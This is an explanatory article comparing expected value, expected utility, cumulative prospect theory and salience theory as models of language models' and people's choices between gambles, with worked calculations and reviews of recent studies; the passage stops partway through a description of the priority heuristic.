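# Does prospect theory predict language models' choices between gambles better than simpler models?

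## Choices between gambles as data about a language model

In the study of decision making, a gamble is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. Psychologists and economists have long asked people to choose between gambles to learn how they trade off a larger payoff against a smaller chance of getting it. The best-known account of these choices is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. According to the theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than equal gains, and act as if some probabilities were larger or smaller than stated.

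Since 2022 researchers have put the same kind of choice to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many have summarised the answers with the parameters of prospect theory. One parameter is loss aversion (λ), the factor by which losses count more than equal gains; a value of 1 means they count equally. Researchers can compute such a number from almost any set of choices, so computing it doesn't show that prospect theory predicts the choices better than a simpler model would. Much of the early work left that question open.

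### From one prompt to a choice frequency

In these experiments, researchers describe a choice to a language model in a few lines of text. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. Their prompt begins, "You will be provided with two options with different payoffs and uncertainties". In the plainest version, they then tell the model to answer with only the letter A or B, and list the options. In one of their three pairs, option A is a gamble that pays 5,000 with probability 0.80 and otherwise nothing, and option B is a sure option that pays 3,500.

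The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For this gamble it is 0.80 × 5,000 + 0.20 × 0 = 4,000, compared with 3,500 for the sure option, so a chooser who cares only about expected value always takes the gamble. People often choose the sure option in pairs like this one. Tversky and Kahneman reported in the 1980s that 78% of their participants preferred a sure 30 dollars to an 80% chance of 45 dollars, although the gamble had an expected value of 36 dollars. Ge and colleagues kept their pairs close to classic ones like this but changed the numbers to make a language model less likely to repeat an answer from its training text.

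An amount counts as a gain or a loss only relative to a reference point, usually what the chooser has before the choice. Ge and colleagues presented each pair twice, once as money to win and once as money to lose. In the loss version, the gamble has an expected value of −4,000 and the sure option −3,500, so the sure option now has the higher expected value. The reference point is less clear in one set of gambles from *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which starts by giving the language model 10 dollars to play with. Losing 8 of them is a loss of 8 if the reference point is 10 dollars and a gain of 2 if it is zero, so the researcher has to choose a reference point before fitting any model.

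A single answer carries little information, because the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 0 the software takes the most probable continuation, and at 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities. Ge and colleagues sent each prompt ten times in each option order at temperature 1 and dropped answers without a valid choice, which left up to 20 answers for each pair under one wording. If the model chooses the gamble in 14 of 20 answers, the choice frequency is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. The researchers found that going from 10 repeats to 50 made little qualitative difference.

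Ge and colleagues found that language models built for conversation often changed their choice when the order of the options was reversed, while those trained for mathematical reasoning hardly did. A language model that always answered A, whichever gamble was labelled A, would choose each gamble with a frequency of 0.50 when the two orders were pooled, the same as one that chose at random.

The newest study to use this method presents many different gambles instead of repeating each one many times. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, simulated 30 participants for each of nine chat models in June 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main condition, each participant made 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Each choice had its own prompt, and half of the prompts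 listed the gamble first. All nine models received the same 30 sets of gambles, which makes them easy to compare. Each model's 30 "participants" are runs of one system facing different gambles, so their spread doesn't show how much 30 people would differ.

### A rule for noise

A strict rule of taking the higher expected value predicts that the gamble wins all 20 answers. Fourteen out of 20 refutes it, and so would 19 out of 20. To be of any use, a choice model has to allow for a chooser that usually, but not always, takes the option with the higher value. The common device is the logit choice rule, a formula that turns a difference in value into a probability:

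P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(gamble) − V(sure option)]))

V is the value that the choice model assigns to an option. It may be the option's expected value, its expected utility, or its value under prospect theory. Expected utility replaces each payoff in the expected value with its utility, which is usually a curved function of the payoff. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the language model chooses the higher-valued option. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, use this rule with expected utility. Ge and colleagues use it with prospect theory and call β "decisiveness".

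Ge and colleagues divide all payoffs by the largest one before fitting. If the largest payoff is 5,000, the gamble has an expected value of 0.80 and the sure option 0.70, a difference of 0.10. The predictions for this pair are then as follows.

| Inverse temperature β | Predicted probability of the gamble | Expected gambles in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 14.6 |
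| 30 | 0.95 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 20.0 |

A β of about 8.5 reproduces the frequency of 0.70, but β can be interpreted only if its units are known. In undivided money the gap is 500, and a β of 0.002 gives the same choice probability as a β of 10 in the table.

The rule also depends on the absolute gap between the options' values, which causes trouble when stakes vary. Another of Ge and colleagues' pairs offers a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4, with expected values of 0.70 and 0.80. With unscaled amounts, a β of 0.01 predicts the better option 99% of the time for the pair with 5,000 but 50% of the time for this one, although the arithmetic is no harder. Rescaling each pair separately removes some of the problem. A curved value function does too, because it shrinks large amounts relative to small ones, so a fitted curve may partly be compensating for a poor noise rule.

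β is estimated from the answers and reflects whatever makes them vary, so despite its name it is not simply the inverse of the sampling temperature, which the experimenter sets. But the sampling temperature does affect β. When the answer is a single letter with no reasoning before it, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of A against B, and therefore halves the fitted β. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 throughout, but three of their language models may have run at another setting, and the service they used did not report the actual setting. Differences in noise between language models can therefore come from the temperature at which the service ran them.

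Expected value with a logit rule still makes a prediction that can fail. As long as β is positive, it predicts that the gamble in the 5,000 or 3,500 pair will be chosen at least half the time. If a language model took the sure 3,500 nine times in ten, no positive value of β could fit that result, but a curved utility function could. For example, raising each payoff to the power 0.5 makes the sure option worth 0.84 and the gamble 0.80, on a scale where 5,000 is worth 1.

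Frequencies above one half are less informative. For example, expected value with a β of 8.5 predicts 0.70, and so does a utility function with a power of 0.9 and a β of 11.4. Researchers cannot separate curvature from noise with one pair of gambles, so they need many pairs with different amounts and probabilities.

### Describing choices without explaining them

A formula can reproduce how often a language model chooses each gamble without resembling anything that happens inside it. Fitting expected value to a language model's answers means treating them as if they came from multiplying 5,000 by 0.80 and comparing the result with 3,500. Some language models write out that multiplication before they answer, while others immediately give the letter of their chosen option. The fit is calculated from the answers alone, so it is the same in both cases. Ge and colleagues accordingly call their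 fitted model "a descriptive summary rather than a definitive mechanism". Marks and Vollberg also limit their claims to behaviour and leave open whether anything inside the language models corresponds to it.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) shows that a parameter can describe a language model's choices without identifying their cause. Yechiam and Tarabeih offered ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, a series of coin tosses with a possible gain of 6 dollars and a possible loss that grew with each toss. They calculated the parameter λ from the loss at which the model stopped accepting. A model that accepts a possible loss of 4 dollars but refuses one of 5 has a λ of 1.35, the average of 6/4 and 6/5.

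In some sessions the prompt began with one of three abstracts from scientific reviews of loss aversion in people, which gave average human values of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The strength of loss aversion in the abstract predicted its strength in the language model's choices. This is less surprising given the instruction to answer using only the information provided. λ describes the choices correctly in each condition, but a reader who saw only the fitted values could not tell that a paragraph in the prompt had changed them.

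### How the fits came to language models

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; journal version 2023) was the first widely cited study of this kind. Binz and Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, more than 13,000 choices between gambles. Only the largest version did better than chance, and it did worse than people. They then compared GPT-3's choice probabilities across matched problems to look for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified, and found three. GPT-3 favoured guaranteed outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower, it changed its choices between gain and loss wordings, and it gave a difference between two small probabilities more weight than the same difference between two larger ones. Prospect theory was built to account for these patterns, but the main analysis fitted none of the theory's parameters, so fitting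 them was a natural next step.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine language models 56 gambles, each paired with seven sure amounts to accept or reject. The point where a model's answers switch gives its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. Only GPT-4 (June 2023 version) and GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 version) switched consistently enough for analysis. The researchers estimated five parameters from 100 samples per prompt and reported an R², the share of variation that the fit accounts for, of 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo.

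Those figures are high, but they are not evidence for prospect theory over other models. Gambles over larger sums have larger certainty equivalents under any sensible choice model, so expected value alone would probably account for much of the same variation, but the paper fits no rival model to test this. The prompts also told the language model each gamble's expected value, which is the simplest rival's prediction. Ross and colleagues caution that utility functions do not completely describe behaviour, and that they could not rule out answers memorised from the original human studies.

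Jia and colleagues used a shorter procedure on ChatGPT-4-Turbo, Claude-3-Opus and Gemini-1.0-Pro. They showed each model three lists of paired gambles and asked for the row at which it would switch from option A to option B. On the first list, A stays the same while the top prize of B rises from 34 to 850, and a chooser who maximises expected value would pick A through row 7 and then switch to B. Over 300 repeats per model, the average loss-aversion parameter λ was 1.48 for ChatGPT-4-Turbo, 2.33 for Gemini-1.0-Pro and 6.32 for Claude-3-Opus.

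The spread is striking, but each run yields only three row numbers, which the procedure converts into three parameters. This leaves no other answers to test the parameters against. The loss aversion estimate depends on one row number from a seven-row list, combined with the curvature from the other two lists. Jia and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They warned that applying prospect theory's value function without first checking it risks circular reasoning, and recommended that later work compare the fit of several models.

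Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that, despite that advice, many studies had interpreted fitted parameters without looking closely at how well the fitted model predicted the choices. A result from the same year shows why such checks matter. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to name its certainty equivalents directly. For gambles with only gains or only losses, these nearly matched the expected values. On a second set, which included gambles that mixed gains with losses, the curvature for gains was slightly below 1 and every other prospect-theory parameter was statistically indistinguishable from 1. Cumulative prospect theory reduces to expected value when all of these parameters equal 1.

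Expected value with a logit rule has one free parameter, β. The versions of prospect theory that Ge and colleagues fit have four, including the parameters for noise. A model that contains a simpler one as a special case can always fit the same choices at least as well, so a close fit is no evidence that the extra parameters improve its predictions. A fair comparison must either penalize each parameter, as the Bayesian information criterion does, or score the models on choices not used in fitting.

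## Expected value, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory

Expected value, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory all calculate a gamble's value by multiplying a number for each payoff by a number for its probability and adding the products. In expected value, these numbers are the stated payoffs and probabilities. Expected utility transforms the payoffs, and cumulative prospect theory transforms both the payoffs and the probabilities.

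### One formula with removable parts

Suppose a gamble pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Its value V under the three models is:

Expected value: V = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Expected utility: V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Cumulative prospect theory: V = π₁v(x₁) + π₂v(x₂) + …

In comparisons with prospect theory, the utility function u is usually a power function that turns a gain of x into x^a and a loss of x into −x^a. When the exponent a is below 1, each extra dollar won adds less utility than the one before, so the chooser prefers a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value. Textbook expected utility applies u to total wealth, so researchers who apply it to gains and losses are already using prospect theory's reference point.

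Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function v separate exponents for gains and losses, and added the loss-aversion factor λ:

v(x) = x^a for a gain of x

v(−x) = −λx^b for a loss of x

The decision weights π come from a weighting function w:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, w uses δ in place of γ. Tversky and Kahneman fitted these formulas separately for each of 25 graduate students. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With γ at 0.61, the function turns a probability of 0.05 into 0.13, 0.50 into 0.42 and 0.95 into 0.79, so small probabilities count for more than their stated values and large ones for less.

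Fixing some of these parameters gives the simpler models. If γ and δ equal 1, the denominator of w becomes p + (1 − p) = 1, so every weight equals its stated probability and the model is prospect theory without probability weighting. Also setting λ to 1 and giving gains and losses the same exponent produces expected utility with a power function. Setting that exponent to 1 as well produces expected value. The logit rule adds the inverse temperature to each model's parameters.

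| Model | Parameters in the valuation | Total with inverse temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | none | 1 |
| Expected utility, power function | a | 2 |
| Prospect theory without probability weighting, one exponent | a, λ | 3 |
| Prospect theory without probability weighting, two exponents | a, b, λ | 4 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, same exponent and weighting for gains and losses | a, λ, γ | 4 |
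| Cumulative prospect theory as published in 1992 | a, b, λ, γ, δ | 6 |

A study can use the name "prospect theory" for a model without probability weighting. The model that Marks and Vollberg call full prospect theory, for example, has four parameters, none of which weights probabilities. Mathematically, it is expected utility with a kink in the utility function at zero. If such a model outperforms the ordinary power function, that is evidence for the kink, but not for or against the decision weights that separate prospect theory from expected utility.

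If both options in every choice involve only gains or only losses, the loss-aversion parameter λ never changes which option has the higher value, because it multiplies the values of both losing options equally. It then acts as a second inverse temperature that applies only to losses. A language model that chose more consistently between losses than between gains would therefore appear loss averse, even if none of its choices involved both gains and losses.

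### Weights that depend on rank

For a gamble with one payoff besides zero, the decision weight is simply w(p). With more payoffs, the weight of each one depends on how it ranks among the others. Take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.10, 50 with probability 0.30 and 10 with probability 0.60. The calculation starts from the best payoff and works down:

| Payoff | Stated probability | Probability of at least this payoff | w of that probability | Decision weight |
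|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.370 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.630 |

The weight of the middle payoff, 50, is w of the probability of getting at least 50 minus w of the probability of getting more than 50, which is 0.370 − 0.186 = 0.184. The best payoff's weight is nearly twice its stated probability, while the middle payoff's weight is more than a third below its stated probability. If the 50 became 150, it would be the best payoff, and its weight would rise from 0.184 to 0.318 even though its probability had not changed.

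With these weights and an exponent of 0.88, the gamble is worth the same as a sure payoff of about 32.2. That is more than its expected value of 31 and more than the 29.6 given by expected utility with the same exponent. The extra weight on the 100 payoff more than offsets the curvature of the value function, so probability weighting doesn't always make people cautious.

Losses get their weights in the same way, but starting from the worst loss. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a die roll that pays the number rolled in dollars if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The three gains together have a probability of one half, as do the three losses. With the median parameters, the gains have a total weight of 0.42 and the losses 0.45. The weights always add up to 1 in a gamble with only gains, but they need not in a mixed gamble like this one.

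The original theory, in Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), converted each probability into a weight separately. This can badly misvalue a gamble with many payoffs. Consider ten equally likely payoffs from 90 to 99. Under the 1992 function, a single probability of 0.10 has a weight of 0.186, so the ten weights would total 1.86, and the gamble would be worth as much as a certain payment of about 190. A chooser would then prefer it to a sure 100, although it never pays more than 99. The 1979 theory avoided such results with an editing phase, in which people simplify the options and discard any that are plainly worse before evaluating the rest. Cumulative weights make that step unnecessary. However, as Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge, the newer theory cannot explain why people sometimes choose a worse option when its inferiority is hard to see.

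If gains and losses share one weighting function, the two versions of prospect theory agree on every gamble with two outcomes, so the choice between them matters mainly for gambles with more outcomes. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) applies both versions and expected utility to gambles that can pay 0, 1 or 2.

### The choice between 5,000 and 3,500

In the pair from the previous section, the gamble pays 5,000 with probability 0.80 and the sure option pays 3,500. The gamble's expected value is 4,000. Under expected utility with an exponent of 0.88, its sure equivalent is 5,000 × 0.80^(1/0.88), or about 3,880. Both models predict that the chooser takes the gamble.

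Prospect theory replaces the 0.80 with w(0.80), which is 0.607 when γ is 0.61. The sure equivalent falls to 5,000 × 0.607^(1/0.88), about 2,840, so the sure 3,500 becomes the better option. Almost all of the change comes from the weighting. Even without curvature, the gamble would be worth about 3,040, still less than 3,500.

The table adds the version in which the same amounts are losses, and expected utility with a stronger curve.

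| Model | Gamble to win 5,000 is worth | Predicted choice | Gamble to lose 5,000 is worth | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4,000 | gamble | −4,000 | sure loss |
| Expected utility, exponent 0.88 | 3,880 | gamble | −3,880 | sure loss |
| Expected utility, exponent 0.50 | 3,200 | sure gain | −3,200 | gamble |
| Cumulative prospect theory, 1992 medians | 2,840 | sure gain | −3,170 | gamble |

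With an exponent of 0.88, only prospect theory predicts the choice of the sure gain. Expected utility predicts it too if the exponent is below about 0.63, and it then also predicts the switch to the gamble for losses, because the power function treats losses as a mirror image of gains. If a language model made both of the choices that prospect theory predicts here, those choices would rule out expected value and expected utility with mild curvature, but not expected utility in general. Distinguishing expected utility from prospect theory requires gambles with other probabilities.

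### Choices that need the extra parts

Dividing both probabilities in the pair by four gives a 20% chance of 5,000 or a 25% chance of 3,500. Under expected utility, this divides the value of both options by four, so the better option stays the same. Prospect theory predicts that a chooser who took the sure 3,500 will now choose the 20% chance of 5,000. The weights are now 0.261 and 0.291, much closer together than 0.607 and 1, and the gambles are worth about 1,090 and 860. This type of reversal is named after the economist Maurice Allais, who published a famous example in 1953.

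Noise complicates the test, but the test still works. Under the logit rule, expected utility predicts a weaker preference when the gap in value between the options shrinks. If a language model took the sure 3,500 in 80% of its answers, expected utility would predict that it takes the 25% chance of 3,500 in about 59%. Expected utility could not predict less than 50%, so a clear majority for the 5,000 gamble in this second choice would count against it.

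Tversky and Kahneman found a related reversal among 156 money managers, using payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, one option paid 25,000 dollars whatever happened. The other paid the same 25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and 75,000 if it was higher. In the second problem, both options paid nothing below 30 points and were otherwise unchanged. Under expected utility, a payoff that both options share cancels out, so a manager should choose the same option in both problems. But 68% of the managers took the sure 25,000 in the first problem, and 77% took the chance of 75,000 in the second. 53% made both of these choices.

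Probability weighting can also make the same person cautious about some gains and adventurous about others. In their main experiment, Tversky and Kahneman showed each student a gamble beside seven sure amounts and asked for a choice between the gamble and each amount. A second list of seven narrowed down the point where the student switched. The screen also displayed the gamble's expected value, as the prompts of Ross and colleagues later did for language models. The students departed from it all the same:

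| Gamble (dollars) | Expected value | Expected utility, exponent 0.88 | Cumulative prospect theory, 1992 medians | Students' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win 100 | 5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 14 |
| 95% chance to win 100 | 95 | 94.3 | 76.9 | 78 |
| 5% chance to lose 100 | −5 | −3.3 | −8.3 | −8 |
| 95% chance to lose 100 | −95 | −94.3 | −83.1 | −84 |

Students valued a small chance of winning above its expected value and a large chance below it. They would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing, but preferred to gamble when a loss was likely. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts. A mirrored power function can produce only two parts at a time. It gets likely gains and losses right and unlikely ones wrong when its exponent is below 1, and does the opposite when the exponent is above 1.

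The prospect theory column matches closely partly because Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the same experiment. The direction of each prediction is more informative than the exact amount. For instance, in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct a choice between a 5% chance of 100 dollars and a sure 5 dollars. Both options have the same expected value, so the expected value model predicts an even split. Expected utility with an exponent of 0.88 predicts the sure amount, and prospect theory with the 1992 medians predicts the gamble.

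Loss aversion applies to choices that mix gains with losses. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how large a possible gain they would need to accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars, and the median answer was 202 dollars. The median was 101 dollars for a possible loss of 50 dollars and 280 dollars for a possible loss of 150. Expected value predicts that people will accept any gamble of this kind in which the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Expected utility with a mirrored power function predicts the same, whatever its exponent, because equal gains and losses cancel.

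A follow-up links the effect to the reference point. Students considered a 50:50 gamble between losing $20 and winning $50, then named the prize that would make a 50:50 gamble between losing $50 and winning that prize just as attractive. The median answer was $112, so they wanted $62 more in prize money to make up for $30 more in possible losses. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every fixed payoff, which turned all the losses into gains. Students now wanted only $29 more in prize money to make up for the same $30 reduction in the lower payoff. A model without a reference point cannot easily explain why the extra prize money they wanted fell by about half when losses were no longer possible.

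### Why 50:50 gambles leave the weighting function out

Even-chance gambles are popular because they are easy to understand and vary only in their amounts. But they involve the weighting function only at a probability of 0.50, so researchers can learn at most two of its values, w(0.50) for gains and w(0.50) for losses, no matter how many of these gambles a language model answers.

Very different weighting functions can give the same weight to a particular probability. The 1992 function and the much simpler curve p^1.25 both give 0.42 at a probability of 0.50, so they would predict the same choices between 50:50 gambles. At a probability of 0.05, however, the 1992 function gives 0.13, which describes a chooser who favors long shots, while p^1.25 gives 0.02, which describes one who avoids them.

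Researchers often cannot recover even the single number, because other parameters absorb it. If a chooser followed prospect theory with the 1992 medians and decided between sure gains and even chances of a larger gain or nothing, a fit without probability weighting would reproduce the choices perfectly, but with an exponent of 0.70 instead of 0.88. If the same chooser accepted or refused even bets with a possible loss, a fit without probability weighting that fixed the exponent at its true value would give a λ of 2.43 instead of 2.25, because λ would absorb the ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight. Gambles between two different positive amounts can in principle separate w(0.50) from the curvature, but they still provide no information about the weights of other probabilities.

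A study that uses only 50:50 gambles can therefore test curvature and loss aversion but not probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that produces Allais-type reversals and the fourfold pattern. Marks and Vollberg accordingly leave probability weighting out of their models.

### How the theories compare on human choices

Tversky and Kahneman considered estimating a model as complex as theirs problematic, so they concentrated on the qualitative patterns. They did not measure how much better their theory predicts than expected utility, but later researchers have made that comparison with larger data sets.

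Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, used 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students in Zurich. Each student had valued the same 50 gambles, half with gains and half with losses. The researchers randomly divided the answers into ten parts and predicted each part with prospect theory fitted to the other nine. They scored the predictions by their average squared difference from the students' answers.

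No formula can predict all of this variation, because different people give different answers about the same gamble. Fudenberg and colleagues found the best achievable score by predicting each answer with the average of the other students' answers about that gamble. They defined a model's completeness as its improvement over expected value divided by the largest achievable improvement.

| Prediction | Error on unseen answers | Completeness |
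|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Average answer for each gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory had four free parameters here: two exponents and two for the shape of the weighting function. It didn't need the loss-aversion parameter λ, because no gamble mixed gains with losses. A version with only one weighting parameter did almost as well, with an error of 68.55.

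The table has no row for expected utility, but a check in the appendix shows roughly where it would stand. Fudenberg and colleagues replaced the expected-value baseline with an expected-utility rule 1,000 times, drawing the rule's curvature at random each time, and the completeness of prospect theory never fell below 89%. This implies that none of the expected-utility rules had an error much below 90, so the best of them achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), reported an error of 99.67 for a fitted expected-utility model. But its formula, as written, compares utilities directly with amounts of money, which pushes the exponent towards 1 and probably makes expected utility look worse than it is.

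These results are strong evidence for prospect theory on this kind of question, but the test was fairly easy. The random split put answers about every gamble into both the fitting and the test data, so the model only had to predict new answers about gambles it had already been fitted to. Allowing for differences between people also improved predictions more than gaining the last few points of completeness would have. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five gambles and fitted prospect theory to each group, the error on other students and other gambles was 57.14. That is lower than the best possible score for a single formula that treats everyone alike, although the test sets differed.

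A high score could also mean that prospect theory is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tested this in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (January 2026) by inventing 1,000 sets of answers to the 25 gambles with gains from the same data. The answers were random, except that each had to lie between the gamble's lowest and highest payoff, and a plainly better gamble had to get a higher value. A three-parameter version of prospect theory fitted these invented answers with 28% of the error of expected value. Its completeness on the real answers was 95%, but it would have done well with nearly any sensible set of answers to such simple gambles. The theory is less flexible when gambles have more payoffs. Its relative error on invented answers rose to 57% for a set of gambles with three outcomes and 83% for a set with six, so a good fit to gambles like those would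 be more impressive.

In the same study, a model with a straight value function and a single parameter for the curve of the weighting function was more complete than a model with two parameters, one for the curvature of the value function and one that raises or lowers the whole weighting function. Expected utility is a special case of the two-parameter model, so it must have been less complete still. For people's valuations of simple gambles, then, most of prospect theory's advantage over expected utility comes from the curve of the weighting function, which 50:50 gambles cannot test.

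Prospect theory's advantage looks smaller in repeated choices. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, analysed 686 people who each made 400 to 560 choices between two gambles and saw the outcomes as they went along. He measured how well a few simple rules, such as picking the option with the better worst outcome, accounted for each person's choices. He then fitted expected value, expected utility and prospect theory to each person, all with a logit rule, and simulated 500 sets of choices from each fitted model. At the 1% significance level, the real choices followed a few rules more closely than the simulated choices did for 65.3% of people with expected value, 57.0% with expected utility and 52.9% with prospect theory.

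Each richer model reproduced a little more of the structure in people's choices, but prospect theory improved on expected utility by only about four percentage points. This comparison does not test predictive accuracy, and the shares depend heavily on how the simulations work. At the 5% level, 61.5% of people exceeded the prospect theory simulations, but 22.7% did when Seror also let the simulations vary which gambles each person had faced.

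This study also used a reduced version of prospect theory, with an exponent, a weighting parameter and the noise parameter but no loss aversion, although some of the gambles involved losses. For about 38% of people, the estimated exponent was at or close to 1, the highest value the fit allowed, so curvature added little or nothing. Seror's formula also ranks gains and losses together in one list from best to worst, whereas Tversky and Kahneman rank them separately. With a single list, someone who gives a 50% chance of a gain less than half the weight must give a 50% chance of a loss more than half. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated that all 25 of their students gave both less than half.

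Seror repeated the analysis on 139 people who each made 70 choices for real money, without feedback. Only 14% exceeded the prospect theory simulations at the 5% level, partly because 70 choices per person give the test less power. The share fell to 1.4% when he used a model that gave each person whichever of six reference points suited them best, such as the status quo or the gamble's expected value.

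## Salience theory, the priority heuristic and regret

Expected value, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory value each option independently of the alternatives, so a gamble that pays 5,000 with probability 0.80 is worth the same whether the alternative is a sure 3,500 or a sure 10. In salience theory, the priority heuristic and regret theory, a gamble's appeal depends on the alternative.

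People sometimes value a gamble differently when they compare it with another. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, offered people a 97% chance of $4 or a 31% chance of $16. When people who chose the safer gamble priced each gamble on its own, they gave average prices of $4.60 for the safer one and $5.20 for the riskier one. When they priced the gambles in the context of the choice, the order switched, with averages of $4.30 for the safer one and $4.10 for the riskier one. The second gap is small and the prices varied widely, but if each gamble has one fixed value, only noise can produce such a switch.

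### Salience theory

According to salience theory, people pay most attention to the outcomes where the options differ most, and give those outcomes extra weight. The calculation starts with a list of states, the combinations of payoffs that the two options can produce together. The choice between the gamble on 5,000 and the sure 3,500 has two states. Either the gamble wins (5,000 against 3,500, with probability 0.80) or it loses (0 against 3,500, with probability 0.20). Bordalo and colleagues measure the contrast in a state with this function, where x and y are the two payoffs and θ is a small positive number:

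contrast(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

With θ at 0.1, the contrast is 1,500/8,500, or 0.18, if the gamble wins and almost 1 if it loses. Because the denominator grows with the payoffs, a difference of 1,500 stands out less between large payoffs than between small ones.

The theory then ranks the states by contrast, multiplies the probability of the top-ranked state by δ, that of the next by δ², and so on, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The discount δ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the δ in prospect theory's weighting function for losses. If δ is 1 and utility is linear, the model reduces to expected value. As δ approaches 0, the top-ranked state gets nearly all the weight.

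| Discount δ | Weight on losing | Value of the gamble | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4,000 | gamble |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 3,680 | gamble |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3,330 | sure 3,500 |

The chooser takes the gamble if δ × 0.80 × 1,500 is greater than 0.20 × 3,500, so δ must be above about 0.58. Bordalo and colleagues found that a δ of about 0.7 and a θ of about 0.1 were consistent with their experiments, though they do not present these as formal estimates. With these values, salience theory predicts the gamble, while prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts the sure amount. In the loss version the contrasts stay the same and the signs flip, so a chooser with a δ of 0.7 accepts the sure loss and one with a δ of 0.5 gambles.

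Salience theory can explain Allais-type reversals without a probability weighting function. If separate draws decide the two gambles from the previous section, a 20% chance of 5,000 and a 25% chance of 3,500, the most salient contrast is now between winning 5,000 and winning nothing (probability 0.15). The contrast between winning nothing and winning 3,500 (probability 0.20) is a close second. The chooser takes the riskier gamble if 750 − 700δ + 75δ² is positive, which is true for every possible δ. A chooser with a δ below 0.58 therefore takes the sure 3,500 in the original pair and the chance of 5,000 in this one.

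The reversal depends on the separate draws. Suppose instead that a single draw ends the game with probability 0.75, and otherwise the chooser gets whichever option they picked beforehand, the original gamble or the sure 3,500. Each option has the same final probabilities as before, but both now pay nothing if the game ends at that draw. Because their payoffs are equal in that state, it cancels out, so the dividing line is again 0.58 and the reversal disappears. Cumulative prospect theory gives each option the same value in both versions, because it uses only that option's own payoffs and probabilities.

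Bordalo and colleagues ran this kind of test with another of Allais's problems, in which both options have a 66% chance of the same payoff. They described this shared payoff as occurring in the same state for both options. About 80% of people then made the same choice whether the shared payoff was 2,400 dollars or nothing, and the usual reversal disappeared.

The choices of the money managers in the previous section are evidence against salience theory. Their options also shared a payoff in the same state, so the theory predicts the same choice in both problems, whatever the value of δ. But just over half of them reversed their choice in the direction prospect theory predicts.

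Salience theory also predicts that the overall level of the payoffs matters. Bordalo and colleagues offered people a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value, in which losing paid 20 dollars less than the sure amount. When the gamble had a 5% chance of winning, 80% of people chose a sure 20 dollars over it, but 65% chose the gamble over a sure 2,100 dollars. Losing meant getting nothing instead of 20 dollars in the first case and 2,080 dollars instead of 2,100 in the second, which is a far weaker contrast.

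The contrast function can give long shots too low a value when they might pay nothing. In the choice between a 5% chance of 100 dollars and a sure 5 dollars, losing has a contrast of 0.98 and winning 0.90. Winning would stand out more than losing only if the prize were above about 510 dollars. With a δ of 0.7, the gamble is worth about 3.55 dollars, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students valued it at 14.

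### The priority heuristic

The priority heuristic does away with multiplying payoffs by probabilities. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people compare one feature of the options at a time and stop at the first difference that is large enough. For two options with only gains and at most two outcomes each, the steps are:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the highest gain on offer, choose the option with the higher minimum.
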